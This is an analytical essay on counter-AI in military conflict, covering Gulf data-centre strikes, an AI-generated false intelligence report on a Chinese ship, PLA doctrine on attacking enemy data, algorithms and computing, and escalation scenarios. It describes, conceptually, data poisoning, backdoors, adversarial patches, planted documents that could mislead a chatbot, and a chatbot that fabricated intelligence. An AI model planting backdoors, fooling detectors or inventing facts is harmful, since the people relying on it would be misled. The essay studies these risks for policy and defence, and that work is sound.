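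The strikes knocked out two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's Emirati region. A zone is a group of data centres that should keep running when another zone fails. If each zone were out of action 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, two or more would be out together only about 0.03% of the time. That estimate is reasonable for power cuts and broken cooling systems, but an enemy can make the zones fail together by sending several drones on one morning. Antena 3's *Dronele Iranului lovesc infrastructura digitală din Golf*, a Romanian article based on The Guardian's report, reports that Amazon's network could cope with the loss of one regional centre but not of a second or third.

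The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that the strikes disrupted about 60 Amazon services and left people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to pay for taxis or check their bank balances. Further attacks in April and July caused more outages. In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the Emirati and Bahraini centres were still offline. The physical damage is far better documented than anything about tyres or decoys, and the evidence comes from a company with no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

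It is much less clear that Iran meant to defeat military AI. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the centres became targets because they were also useful to the US military. According to Mediafax's *Nu doar rafinăriile sunt bombardate*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had published a list of 29 technology sites they considered legitimate targets, including some linked to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. Amazon is one of the contractors in a roughly $9 billion programme that supplies the US military with cloud computing.

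CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) instead treats the strikes as part of a strategy to inflict economic pain, alongside attacks on refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. Both explanations may be true. Iranian state television gave a third explanation, that the attack was meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. That would make it more of a probe than an attempt to disable a known system.

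*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, and possibly other systems, on Amazon's cloud. The military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. These systems may not have been running in the Gulf, since Amazon's customers can choose a region on another continent. Mediafax mentions an American strike on an Iranian data centre, but this likewise is not yet evidence that anyone's military AI stopped working.

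Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* also lists undersea cables among the things an enemy might attack to disable AI, but gives no example of such an attack.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an analyst had prepared it with AI. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, the analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

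Commanders treated the report like any other. Aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's role in it and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and had almost started a war.

As far as anyone has reported, this was an error, but an attack could have had the same result. An enemy might have planted a false cargo record on a website, or hidden an instruction in a document that the chatbot read. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need the analyst's exact question, every document the chatbot retrieved and the version of the model. If the false claim appears in one of the documents, they can try to find out who wrote it; otherwise, the chatbot probably made it up.

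Outsiders can do none of this. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the mistake a hallucination, meaning that the model invented the answer. That may well be right, but the published facts would also fit a misread document. CNN's sources told it that similar errors had happened before, and that the US military has no common guidelines for catching them. Frequent innocent errors help hide an attack, because staff who expect occasional mistakes have little reason to suspect an enemy.

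### Failures that look like attacks

During a US Navy test at a California harbour on 23 June 2025, an unmanned boat under tow received an unintended command, accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The AI Incident Database (2026) attributes the accident to software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boat's own systems and separate autonomy software. An intruder who sent the boat a false command could have caused the same accident. The Navy could rule out an intruder only by examining its records of who sent which commands, and in a war it might not recover the boat.

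Frequent ordinary faults make attacks harder to detect. In 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook friendly fighters for enemies over the Red Sea and opened fire. According to one account of the investigation, summarised in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. This was not an AI case and nobody blamed enemy action, but faults this frequent could hide an attack. If breakdowns occur at random, the daily number typically varies by about 3.3. Even a crew that knew the normal rate exactly would need about 44 days of records to detect, with reasonable confidence, an enemy causing one extra breakdown a day, and an enemy who needed only one breakdown at the right moment would leave no trend to detect.

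Investigators can sometimes find the cause of a failure when they have the equipment and the records. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that army investigators traced the failure to a software timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the system ran. If Iraq had tried a new deception that day, it would have had good reason to believe the deception had worked.

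Investigations often find no single cause. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, an inquiry blamed several factors, including the way the system classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and the absence of an identity signal from the aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses the case to show how automated tools change the errors that people make in war. If an enemy had also attacked the system, investigators might have found the attack and still been unable to say whether it mattered.

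Accounts of the February 2026 missile strike on an Iranian school conflict over AI's role, even though nobody suggests that an enemy tampered with the targeting system. OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), an incident summary marked as AI-generated, attributes more than 160 civilian deaths to an AI recognition error. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Former military leaders told Semafor that the nearby Revolutionary Guard complex would have been chosen as a target in advance, whereas AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets.

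The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures, a missed note from an analyst and systems that did not share data. That account seems the most reliable of the three because it describes an investigation. But anyone listing military AI failures from the OECD's summary alone would count the strike as a clear case of mistaken recognition.

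### Why so few cases survive

Armies have good reason to keep successful attacks on AI systems secret, and their victims do not want to reveal a weakness. If armies had carried out 20 successful attacks and each had a 2% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 67% chance that the public had heard of none of them. The lack of a confirmed case from a war is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks fail. It is not evidence that they succeed either, because failed attacks are just as likely to stay hidden.

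Claims that become public often serve somebody's purpose. PressTV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, presents the damage to the data centres as permanent and as a blow against American infrastructure. The outage is real, but the story credits Iran with a military effect that nobody has demonstrated. Companies and officials who want money for defences also have an incentive to exaggerate, though a milder one. ExecutiveGov's article, for example, claims that 250 poisoned documents posted online can plant a backdoor in a language model of any size. The experiments by Souly and colleagues don't support so broad a claim.

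Repeated coverage can also make evidence look stronger than it is. At least half a dozen outlets have described the Chinese ship, but their accounts go back to one CNN report based on four anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the command involved answered CNN's request for comment. The story may still be accurate, since CNN had four sources with knowledge of the event rather than one.

Even a well-documented failure may have a more ordinary cause than an attack on a model. A drone that misses a camouflaged lorry may have lost its satellite signal to a jammer, or its camera may have been unable to see through the net. A recording from the drone's software would be better evidence if it showed the software detecting the lorry, then losing it when the crew unrolled a patterned sheet, while the picture stayed clear enough for a person to see the lorry. If that recording survived, the side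 that launched the drone would have it, and would use it to retrain the model rather than publish it.

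## Official documents and the problem of secrecy

Governments publish plans and budgets for military AI much more readily than records of how it failed. A strategy is good evidence of what officials want, and a contract shows what they agreed to pay for. Neither is evidence that the system works, because both would read the same whether the project later succeeded or failed.

### American policy

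On 9 January 2026 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that ordered seven "pace-setting projects" (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Swarm Forge, brings combat units together with technology companies to find new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities". Ender's Foundry is meant to improve simulations so that US forces stay ahead of enemies who use AI. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours, which would be valuable to anyone attacking a model that its owner keeps changing.

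The strategy's published text doesn't use the term "counter-AI" or assign any project specifically to attack an opponent's models. But the strategy has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether such a project exists.

Officials must arrange to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Frequent replacement could protect US forces from an attack prepared for an older model. However, an enemy may be able to practise on a commercial model from the day of its release, up to a month before US forces receive it. Thirty days also leaves little time for testing; DARPA's red-team programme, SABER, plans nine months for each of its two exercises.

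The Department of the Air Force (2026) treats counter-AI as a defensive problem in its AI strategy, which was cleared for publication in April. The department promises systems that are resilient against "novel, AI-specific threats" and have a fallback if they fail, but it leaves the details to a later plan.

Budgets are hard to interpret because most spending on military AI has nothing to do with attacking or protecting models. Cyber Command, which runs the US military's operations in computer networks, first had dedicated money for AI in 2026, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). It is using the money to try out commercial AI and to build infrastructure that lets operators switch between models. Switching would help if an enemy compromised one model, but the command says it wants to keep up with new technology. SABER's two announced contracts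 total only about $7.9 million, but they are better evidence of spending on counter-AI because they pay for attacks on AI.

In 2019, Nick Wager, an American official at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, told Breaking Defense that the weaknesses of autonomous systems were as much an opportunity as a vulnerability. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece, goes further and calls for a doctrine that would include polluting China's language models and damaging computer hardware with radio-frequency weapons. Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues for secretly poisoning rivals' training data under Title 50, the part of American law that covers covert action. Both are proposals by individuals, and neither shows that the government does such things or has decided against them.

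### Chinese military writing

Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, discuss counter-AI openly. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), by Peter Singer and Tye Graham, describes a May 2025 article in the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*. The article recommends attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power all at once. Kunertova divides military AI into the same three parts.

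Troops would attack the data by feeding in false or corrupted examples and by using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another on radar, in heat and in engine vibration. They would attack the algorithms by crafting inputs that exploit a model's weak spots or confuse the reward signals that guide it, so that it wastes time on searches. Missiles or hackers could destroy computing centres, and electromagnetic noise could tie up the enemy's processors.

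Defense One concludes that the PLA treats enemy AI as a set of targets and assigns work on attacking each one. A newspaper series alone is not enough to support that conclusion. The Chinese sources vary widely in authority, as the table shows.

| Evidence | Standing | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping's goal of "intelligentization" | Official priority | China wants AI throughout its armed forces |
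| Rules on collecting, labelling and tracking data | Guidance to units | Officials want better control of their data |
| Drone drills with real and false targets, August 2023 | Training | At least one air force regiment practises against decoys |
| The plan to attack data, algorithms and computing power | Commentary in an official newspaper | Military writers see enemy AI as a target |
| A 2024 list of techniques, including backdoors | Study by PLA researchers | The researchers know the academic field |

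*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), describes intelligentization as one of Xi's top priorities. But intelligentization is a policy on adopting AI, and the specific advice on defeating an opponent's AI comes mostly from commentary and research.

The commentary may also be changing. A PLA Daily (2021) article on fighting unmanned systems discussed air defences, shoulder-fired missiles and other ways to stop drones, with examples from the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. The 2025 article is about misleading the software inside such systems, which is much closer to counter-AI in the narrow sense, though two articles cannot establish a trend.

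An exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert comes closer to evidence of performance. A "Blue" force fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as "Red" artillery, but many of the targets were decoy guns or false signatures of troops. Firing revealed Blue's positions, and the exercise's controllers ruled that it had lost more than half its fire units. Defense One's account doesn't distinguish targets chosen by software from those chosen by people, and decoy guns might have fooled human observers just as well. It also doesn't compare the result with an exercise without decoys.

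PLA writers worry about their own systems too. In April 2025, *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could become dependent on AI, and recommended war games in which officers practise overruling bad advice. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper has also warned about models that alter facts to agree with their users. If instructors record how often officers catch a wrong recommendation, the PLA will have some of the evidence on how people work with AI that the US National Academies found missing, though it has little reason to publish it.

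Procurement records show what the PLA wants to buy. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, and finds an emphasis on AI that would counter American advantages, particularly by detecting US naval forces. These requests are better evidence of the systems an opponent might one day attack than of counter-AI work, since using AI to find a ship is not counter-AI. A separate CSET study covers 2,857 contract awards, which are better evidence of spending than requests are. Neither kind of record shows whether the supplier delivered something that worked. Nouwens (2025) concludes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has brought AI into its forces.

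Chinese companies advertise radar-absorbing coatings, false-signal generators and inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. These advertisements show that the products are for sale, and perhaps that the companies expect demand.

### Smaller forces and allies

Counter-AI could appeal to countries that cannot match the largest military AI programmes. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in Taiwan's naval journal, 張 argues that Chinese decision software can fill in missing information about a battle and so undo the Taiwanese navy's efforts to hide its ships. He recommends polluting the software's data and using decoys.

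The essay in The Forge, the Australian defence publication, similarly argues that a country with a small budget, such as Australia, should specialise in breaking other countries' AI by exploiting its dependence on data and predictable behaviour. This is one author's argument, not Australian policy, and the essay criticises the government's 2024 investment programme for treating AI as a supporting technology.

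The essay's text puts China's spending on AI in 2022 at $242 billion, but a table in the same essay gives that figure as China's entire defence budget. The table, based on data from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, puts China's annual military research spending on AI at between $0.3 billion and $1.6 billion. The ranges are $0.8 billion to $2.5 billion for the United States and $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion for the United Kingdom, whose figure is estimated from project budgets because its defence ministry had made no public pledge. Australia still spends far less, about half a billion dollars over ten years through its main technology fund, but the gap is much smaller than the text suggests. None of these figures separates counter-AI from other work on AI.

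Kunertova's advice to NATO to "deter by ambiguity" is a think tank's recommendation, which the alliance need not follow. Russia's use of tyres and painted outlines is evidence of its practice but not of its doctrine.

### From intelligence to use

An army that wants to hide its missile launchers from the detector on an enemy's reconnaissance drone first has to learn which model the drone uses, what its sensors record, how the software prepares the images and what data trained the model. Hoffman (2021), in the CSET study *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, calls an attacker's knowledge of a target model "box knowledge". This knowledge may be out of date or wrong. A drone captured in spring may carry a different model from those that fly in autumn, and the enemy could plant a false model on a network for attackers to steal.

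Without a copy of the detector, the army's engineers must train a substitute. They will probably have to use their own pictures, which may differ from the enemy's in the height they were taken from, the season and the camera. These differences may be much larger than those in RAND's test of a small classifier.

The engineers then design a pattern, print it and test it from the air. If the real drone shrinks its pictures more than the stand-in does, the pattern could pass every test and still fail in use. Testing outdoors also means that a single satellite picture of the pattern could give the enemy something to train against.

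Next, the army has to produce the pattern in quantity and teach crews to use it. Mud, a fold in the sheet or a launcher parked at the wrong angle could spoil the effect. Each additional person who handles the pattern also increases the risk of a leak.

The enemy may update the detector during these preparations. If each monthly update has a 30% chance of making the pattern useless, the pattern has a 49% chance (0.7²) of surviving two updates and about a 12% chance of surviving six. Suppose that the army also has an 80% chance of having identified the right model, a 60% chance that its pattern transfers from the stand-in, and a 90% chance that the crews use it properly. With two months of preparation, the overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.49, or about 21%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an attack can be likely to fail even when no single step is hopeless.

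Using the attack further shortens the time it stays effective. If the enemy finds one launcher by other means and checks the drone's recordings, it can add the pattern to its training data. The attackers may not learn that the pattern has stopped working until they lose a launcher.

An attack on commercial antivirus software was also short-lived. Hoffman describes how researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber used public information to work out how a model from the company Cylance classified files. They found strings of characters that the model strongly associated with harmless programs. When they added these strings to 384 malicious files, the model accepted 84% of the files. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the flaw as a "universal bypass" and said it had fixed the flaw soon after learning of it. Skylight could study a product sold to the public, but an army usually has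 no such access to an enemy's detector.

The Go experiments showed that retraining doesn't always stop an attack. An army that understands why a detector fails may be able to make a new pattern quickly. Trained engineers, a good collection of enemy equipment and a fast way to test ideas could therefore be more useful than any particular pattern.

### Breaking in before a war

Hoffman argues that states have a reason to break into one another's networks long before a conflict, because attackers need knowledge of the models they plan to target. He is writing about models that protect computer networks, not models used in weapons, and he presents the argument as a speculative worst case. He assumes that machine learning will make powerful automated cyber defences possible and that the weaknesses found in today's research will persist.

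An attacker may have little chance to study a rival's guarded model, and repeated probing could alert the owner. The development stage may be easier to reach. An intruder there could steal the training data or the model, or plant a backdoor in a ready-made model that engineers will use to build several others. In one experiment that Hoffman cites, researchers changed 1% of a model's training data, and the model then accepted malicious files 97% of the time when they carried a hidden mark. An attacker has to plant such a backdoor before the system enters service, perhaps years before anyone knows whether there will be a war.

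States that only want to defend themselves may have the same incentive. Developers cannot train a model against every possible attack, and training against one may make it more vulnerable to another. If they knew which attacks a rival had prepared, they could train against those, and the rival's network is an obvious place to look for that information.

The victim cannot easily tell whether someone who copies a model wants to learn from it, improve their own defences or design an attack. Even if the victim finds the intrusion, it has no quick way to check whether the thief has discovered a serious flaw. It may assume the worst and break into the thief's network in return. In a crisis, a state that has prepared an attack may be tempted to use it before an update makes it useless.

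Hoffman acknowledges that cyber operations have rarely provoked a forceful response, and that most have been espionage and subversion well below the level of war. If an attack on an unfamiliar model takes a long time to prepare, a state also cannot retaliate with one immediately, which could slow a crisis down. He recommends that rivals clarify their intentions and explore limits on the most destabilising operations.

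### Whether transfer makes break-ins unnecessary

Attackers would not need to steal a model if attacks transferred perfectly between models, but the experimental results are too mixed to dismiss Hoffman's argument. RAND's attack on a small classifier transferred well, while the car patch, the Go attack and most of the umbrella patterns were much less reliable on unfamiliar systems. Transfer seems good enough only for an attacker who can tolerate failure.

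How much this matters depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Hoffman cites the chief scientist of the security company CrowdStrike, who calculated that if a defence stops 99% of attacks, an attacker with 500 tries has a better than 99% chance of getting through. This assumes that the tries are independent. Hoffman notes that attackers can probe network defences repeatedly but may meet autonomous weapons only occasionally. The crew of a missile launcher, for example, may have only one chance to hide from a passing drone. In this respect his argument is stronger for weapons than for the network defences he wrote about.

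It is weaker in other respects. An enemy may be able to recover a model from a crashed drone, practise on a public model or use nets and decoys, all without breaking into any network.

Attackers therefore probably have the most reason to break into systems that never leave guarded buildings and that rely on private data, such as headquarters software that recommends targets. But an intruder who reaches the model may find the targeting plans on the same network, and stealing them could be more useful than misleading the model.

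### Whether to reveal the weapon

A secret capability cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know about it, but some capabilities may stop working once the enemy learns of them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these "clandestine capabilities". A new tank still works after its unveiling, but a method of disabling missiles by exploiting a software flaw may not. Proving that such a method exists may help the enemy find a countermeasure, yet the enemy is unlikely to believe a claim made without proof.

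A military can lose a capability when an adversary learns of it, as happened with American submarine tracking. In the 1960s, the United States was very successful at following Soviet ballistic-missile submarines. After a spy ring revealed this to the Soviets, the United States took years to regain some of the ability it had lost.

Green and Long suggest that governments deciding whether to reveal a capability consider how unusual it is and how easily the enemy could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called Canopy Wing for interfering with Soviet military communications. Concealment made sense because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But in 1983 the Reagan administration revealed intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean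 airliner. The ability to intercept such conversations was not unique, and countering it with new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) concludes that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt the enemy's ability to respond. By this reasoning, most attacks on a particular model should stay secret, because retraining the model against a known example often takes little effort, while the attack may have taken months to develop. An army that can quickly produce new attacks has less to lose by demonstrating an old one.

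A state can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked but apparently gave them false information about how. In a 1988 assessment, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise recommends demonstrating what a force can do while concealing the technical details.

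Demonstrating an attack without revealing how it works would be difficult with an adversarial patch, because anyone who sees the demonstration can photograph the pattern. It would be easier with a backdoor, whose owner could make a rival's model fail without showing the trigger. But the rival might then replace the model, which would remove the backdoor even if no one had found it. A false claim to have planted a backdoor might also lead a rival to spend months replacing a sound model if it could not rule the claim out, and the proofs on undetectable backdoors suggest that it may not be able to. Hoffman discusses this kind of attack on a defender's trust, though his example is the alleged use of fake malware samples to make competing antivirus programs flag harmless files.

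Revealing a method also risks spreading the technology to others, as Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*. This risk seems particularly large for software, because a third country or a criminal group could copy a published attack almost for free.

Secrecy can also make a weapon less effective. Holmes points out that a force may use a weapon badly if it never practises with it in realistic conditions. Green and Long add that strict limits on access exclude many officers. Participants in classified war games may know only that a secret capability exists and will supposedly work. One American war-gamer called this "magic pixie dust". A commander who knows only this much about a counter-AI tool cannot judge how much to rely on it.

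### What an inspector could check

Inspectors could count decoys, jammers and radar reflectors, but most of these also work against people or ordinary sensors, so inspectors would learn little about counter-AI from the total. The digital part of counter-AI is much easier to hide. A colour pattern of 500 by 500 pixels takes up about 750 kilobytes without compression, less than many photographs. A state could delete the file in front of an inspector and keep a copy elsewhere.

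Finding attack tools would prove little, because defenders need them too. The Chinese company RealAI sells RealSafe, software that automatically creates inputs to fool a model and checks how well the model resists them. Tencent Cloud runs a red-team programme for large models. Defense One points out that such products, though sold for defence, also improve the skills needed to attack an opponent's algorithms. The same is true of SABER. A ban on attack software would make it harder for armed forces to test their own systems.

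A stand-in model built to imitate one rival's detector, and stored with pictures from that rival's cameras, would be better evidence of an offensive purpose. It would still be ambiguous, because an army might build the model to train its own troops against realistic opponents.

An inspector could instead test the skill of a state's engineers by giving them a week with an unfamiliar detector and counting how often their patterns hid a vehicle from it. Success would show real ability without revealing a weapon prepared for a particular enemy, but a state that wanted to look weak could fail on purpose, so failure would show nothing. The test would also leave out the intelligence work, which may be the hardest part of a real attack.

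To let inspectors check a defence, a state could give them a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the inspectors trusted the computer that calculated the code, they could later confirm, without seeing the parameters, that a drone carried the same model that had passed a test. But the confirmation would last only until the next update, and the test would cover only the attacks that the testers had tried. Letting a rival's inspectors choose the attacks would make the test more convincing, but it would teach them how the model fails.

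The problem is milder for warships, because outsiders can at least photograph and count them. Holmes notes that China's newest destroyers resemble American ones, but that outsiders struggle to judge in peacetime whether the Chinese ships would fight as well.

Limits on how states use counter-AI methods might be easier to check than limits on possessing them. For example, states could agree not to poison the public malware collections that civilian defenders around the world use to train their models. Investigators could examine those collections and sometimes find the tampered files, though they would still have to prove who put them there.

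## Scenario studies of crisis and escalation

States struggle to check one another's counter-AI capabilities, but in a crisis their leaders would still have to act on what they believed. There is no publicly confirmed case of a government responding to an attack on its military AI, so researchers write invented but plausible scenarios to help experts discuss what might happen and how governments could prevent it.

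Two studies from 2026 use this method. The UK Foreign Office commissioned RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a peer-reviewed study published on 29 September. NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist funded Kunertova's study for the Atlantic Council.

### How attacks on AI could affect stability

RAND analysed five scenarios in which an enemy attacks AI used by armed forces or critical national infrastructure, to assess how such attacks would affect strategic stability. RAND's companion study on command and control (C2), *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage by using force, for example by striking first.

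According to RAND, AI that only seems vulnerable can make UK defence less credible to adversaries and allies. Suppose Britain threatens to destroy any force that invades an ally, and relies on AI to find the targets. If the invader believes it can stop the AI from finding them, the threat deters it less, even if the belief is wrong. Britain would struggle to correct that belief without revealing how its defence works. An earlier RAND paper on AI and nuclear war likewise warned that deterrence depends partly on what states think AI can do.

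RAND also found that attackers may have an advantage over defenders when AI systems are the target. Earlier experiments only partly support this, since attackers broke most published defences but Zhang and colleagues found many hiding attacks impractical. The attacker probably has the advantage against a public language model, but often not against an unfamiliar detector on a drone. If both sides believe that a first attack on the other's AI would succeed, each has a reason to attack first.

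### Telling sabotage from malfunction

Models also fail when no one is attacking them, and RAND warns that because these failures are hard to tell from attacks, they can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. The problem is worse in a crisis, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose that software for detecting missile launches breaks down on 2% of days for ordinary reasons. In peacetime, officials put the chance of a successful attack on it at 0.1% a day. If the software fails, the chance that an enemy caused the failure is about 0.1/(2 + 0.1), or 5%. In a crisis, the officials raise their estimate of a successful attack to 2% a day, so an identical failure now seems as likely to be an attack as a fault.

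Technicians then find a clue that appears in 60% of attacks and 20% of ordinary faults. The clue raises the chance of an attack to only 13% in peacetime, but to 75% in the crisis. A leader with an hour to decide might retaliate on that basis, and if the officials' estimates are right, one in four such retaliations would be for an ordinary fault.

Better engineering reduces this danger by making ordinary breakdowns rarer, but it also makes it harder for a government to believe that a given failure is innocent. If ordinary breakdowns fall to 0.2% of days, about 91% of the failures that still occur in the crisis will be attacks.

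Leaders can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an attack as a fault. Participants in Kunertova's workshop worried that people under time pressure would rely more on AI outputs that an enemy might have corrupted.

Investigators may not control the evidence they need. According to the companion RAND study, command and control increasingly depends on commercial clouds, satellites and undersea cables, which complicates attribution. A military may have to ask a company for records before it can tell whether anyone attacked the system. RAND adds that the spread of the technology lets non-state groups carry out attacks, so a government that has ruled out a malfunction may still blame the wrong enemy.

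### When nuclear and conventional forces share systems

Misattribution is most dangerous when the failed system also serves nuclear forces. RAND warns that an enemy could hit nuclear command by accident because nuclear and conventional command are entangled. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives examples of such entanglement in a 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear escalation. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system can launch missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads.

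A hypothetical crisis, not taken from either study, shows how an attack on such a system could cause escalation. State A plans a conventional missile strike on state B's airfields. To gain a few minutes, it corrupts the software that B uses to recognise launches in satellite data. B also relies on this software for warning of a nuclear attack. When the satellite display stops matching the ground radar, B's officers cannot tell whether the software has failed, A is hiding a conventional strike, or A is about to use nuclear weapons. As a precaution, B moves its mobile nuclear launchers out of their garages. A sees the launchers move and concludes that B is preparing to strike first.

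SIPRI would call this inadvertent escalation, in which a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to. To avoid it, A would have had to know that B used one program for both purposes, and B would probably keep that secret.

According to SIPRI, just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said they intend to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In this crisis, people make every decision, but with corrupted information. In *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, Saltini (2024) raises the same concern about surveillance systems that supply information to nuclear command. She adds that failures spreading through networked conventional forces could, in extreme cases, lead a state to consider limited nuclear use as a last resort.

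The story is easy to follow, which can make it seem more likely than it is. It has five steps: A's attack, its success, B's suspicion, B's alert and A's misreading of that alert. If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance. Adding another step might make the story more convincing, but it would lower that figure. Scenario analysis can identify such a path and show where someone could interrupt it, for instance by separating the two warning programs, but nobody has observed enough crises of this kind to estimate the real probabilities.

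### The Baltic drone attack

Kunertova began with published documents and background interviews, then tested her assumptions on policy experts and academics at a closed, unclassified workshop in Washington. Participants considered how to respond to an AI-enabled saturation attack on the Baltic region, in which large numbers of drones overwhelm the defences.

Participants had seven options. They tended to put diplomacy and electronic warfare first, often together, followed by conventional force, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and microwaves. They thought economic sanctions would help only in the medium term. They judged a nuclear weapon designed for its electromagnetic pulse the least likely and most escalatory response, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

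The physics of electromagnetic pulses supports caution about the nuclear option. A nuclear explosion below an altitude of 30 kilometres would spread its pulse over a radius of only 5 to 16 kilometres, but one at high altitude could affect a whole continent. The side under attack could not tell a low-yield weapon from a high-yield one, so the attacker would struggle to signal that it meant the strike to be limited.

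The rest of the ranking is harder to interpret. Kunertova says participants ranked the responses by how escalatory they seemed, but she calls the top ones the "most preferred" in her summary. Sanctions might be less escalatory than shooting down drones but still too slow to be anyone's first choice. The study also doesn't report the number of participants or the votes, so readers cannot tell whether almost everyone or only a bare majority put electronic warfare ahead of cyberattacks.

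Kunertova concludes that military AI does not in itself lower the nuclear threshold, and that leaders respond to the target, the physical damage and the casualties. This is plausible, but she goes too far in saying the workshop "confirmed" it. Participants did not compare the attack with an identical one by human-controlled drones. They were also judging NATO's options, and Russian leaders may have a different threshold. As she notes, Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use.

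In the Baltic scenario, NATO also defends itself against AI. The scenario does not test what NATO would do if an enemy disabled the alliance's own AI, the situation that concerns RAND.

Experimental war games could test this more directly. Kunertova cites one by Lin-Greenberg indicating that attacks on large drones are less likely to cause escalation than attacks on aircraft with crews. Researchers could tell half the teams that an AI warning system had failed and the other half that an ordinary radar had failed, keeping everything else the same. They would need many teams, because even if 12 of 20 teams retaliated in one group and 6 of 20 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. Even a clear result would only show how players behave, but real leaders might be more cautious.

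### Four possible futures

Kunertova also describes four futures, based on whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage and whether it makes their adversaries feel more threatened.

| | Adversaries feel no more threatened | Adversaries feel more threatened |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives a real advantage | Guarded opportunism (judged most plausible) | Brave new world (judged less likely but most dangerous) |
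| AI gives no decisive advantage | AI fatigue (judged least likely) | Minority report |

In the "guarded opportunism" scenario, attackers routinely cut cables and break into data centres without starting a war. NATO responds slowly because it depends on member governments for some cyber operations. In the "brave new world" scenario, autonomous systems fight one another faster than people can intervene. States turn to microwaves, lasers and electromagnetic pulses to stop these systems, and more countries acquire nuclear weapons for this purpose.

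The "Minority report" scenario may be the most relevant to counter-AI, because its crisis does not depend on anyone's technology working. In it, leaders overestimate AI, rush unfinished systems into service and interpret a rival's routine exercises as cover for a surprise attack. A false claim to be able to disable an enemy's AI could have a similar effect, because an enemy that believed it might act before losing the use of its systems.

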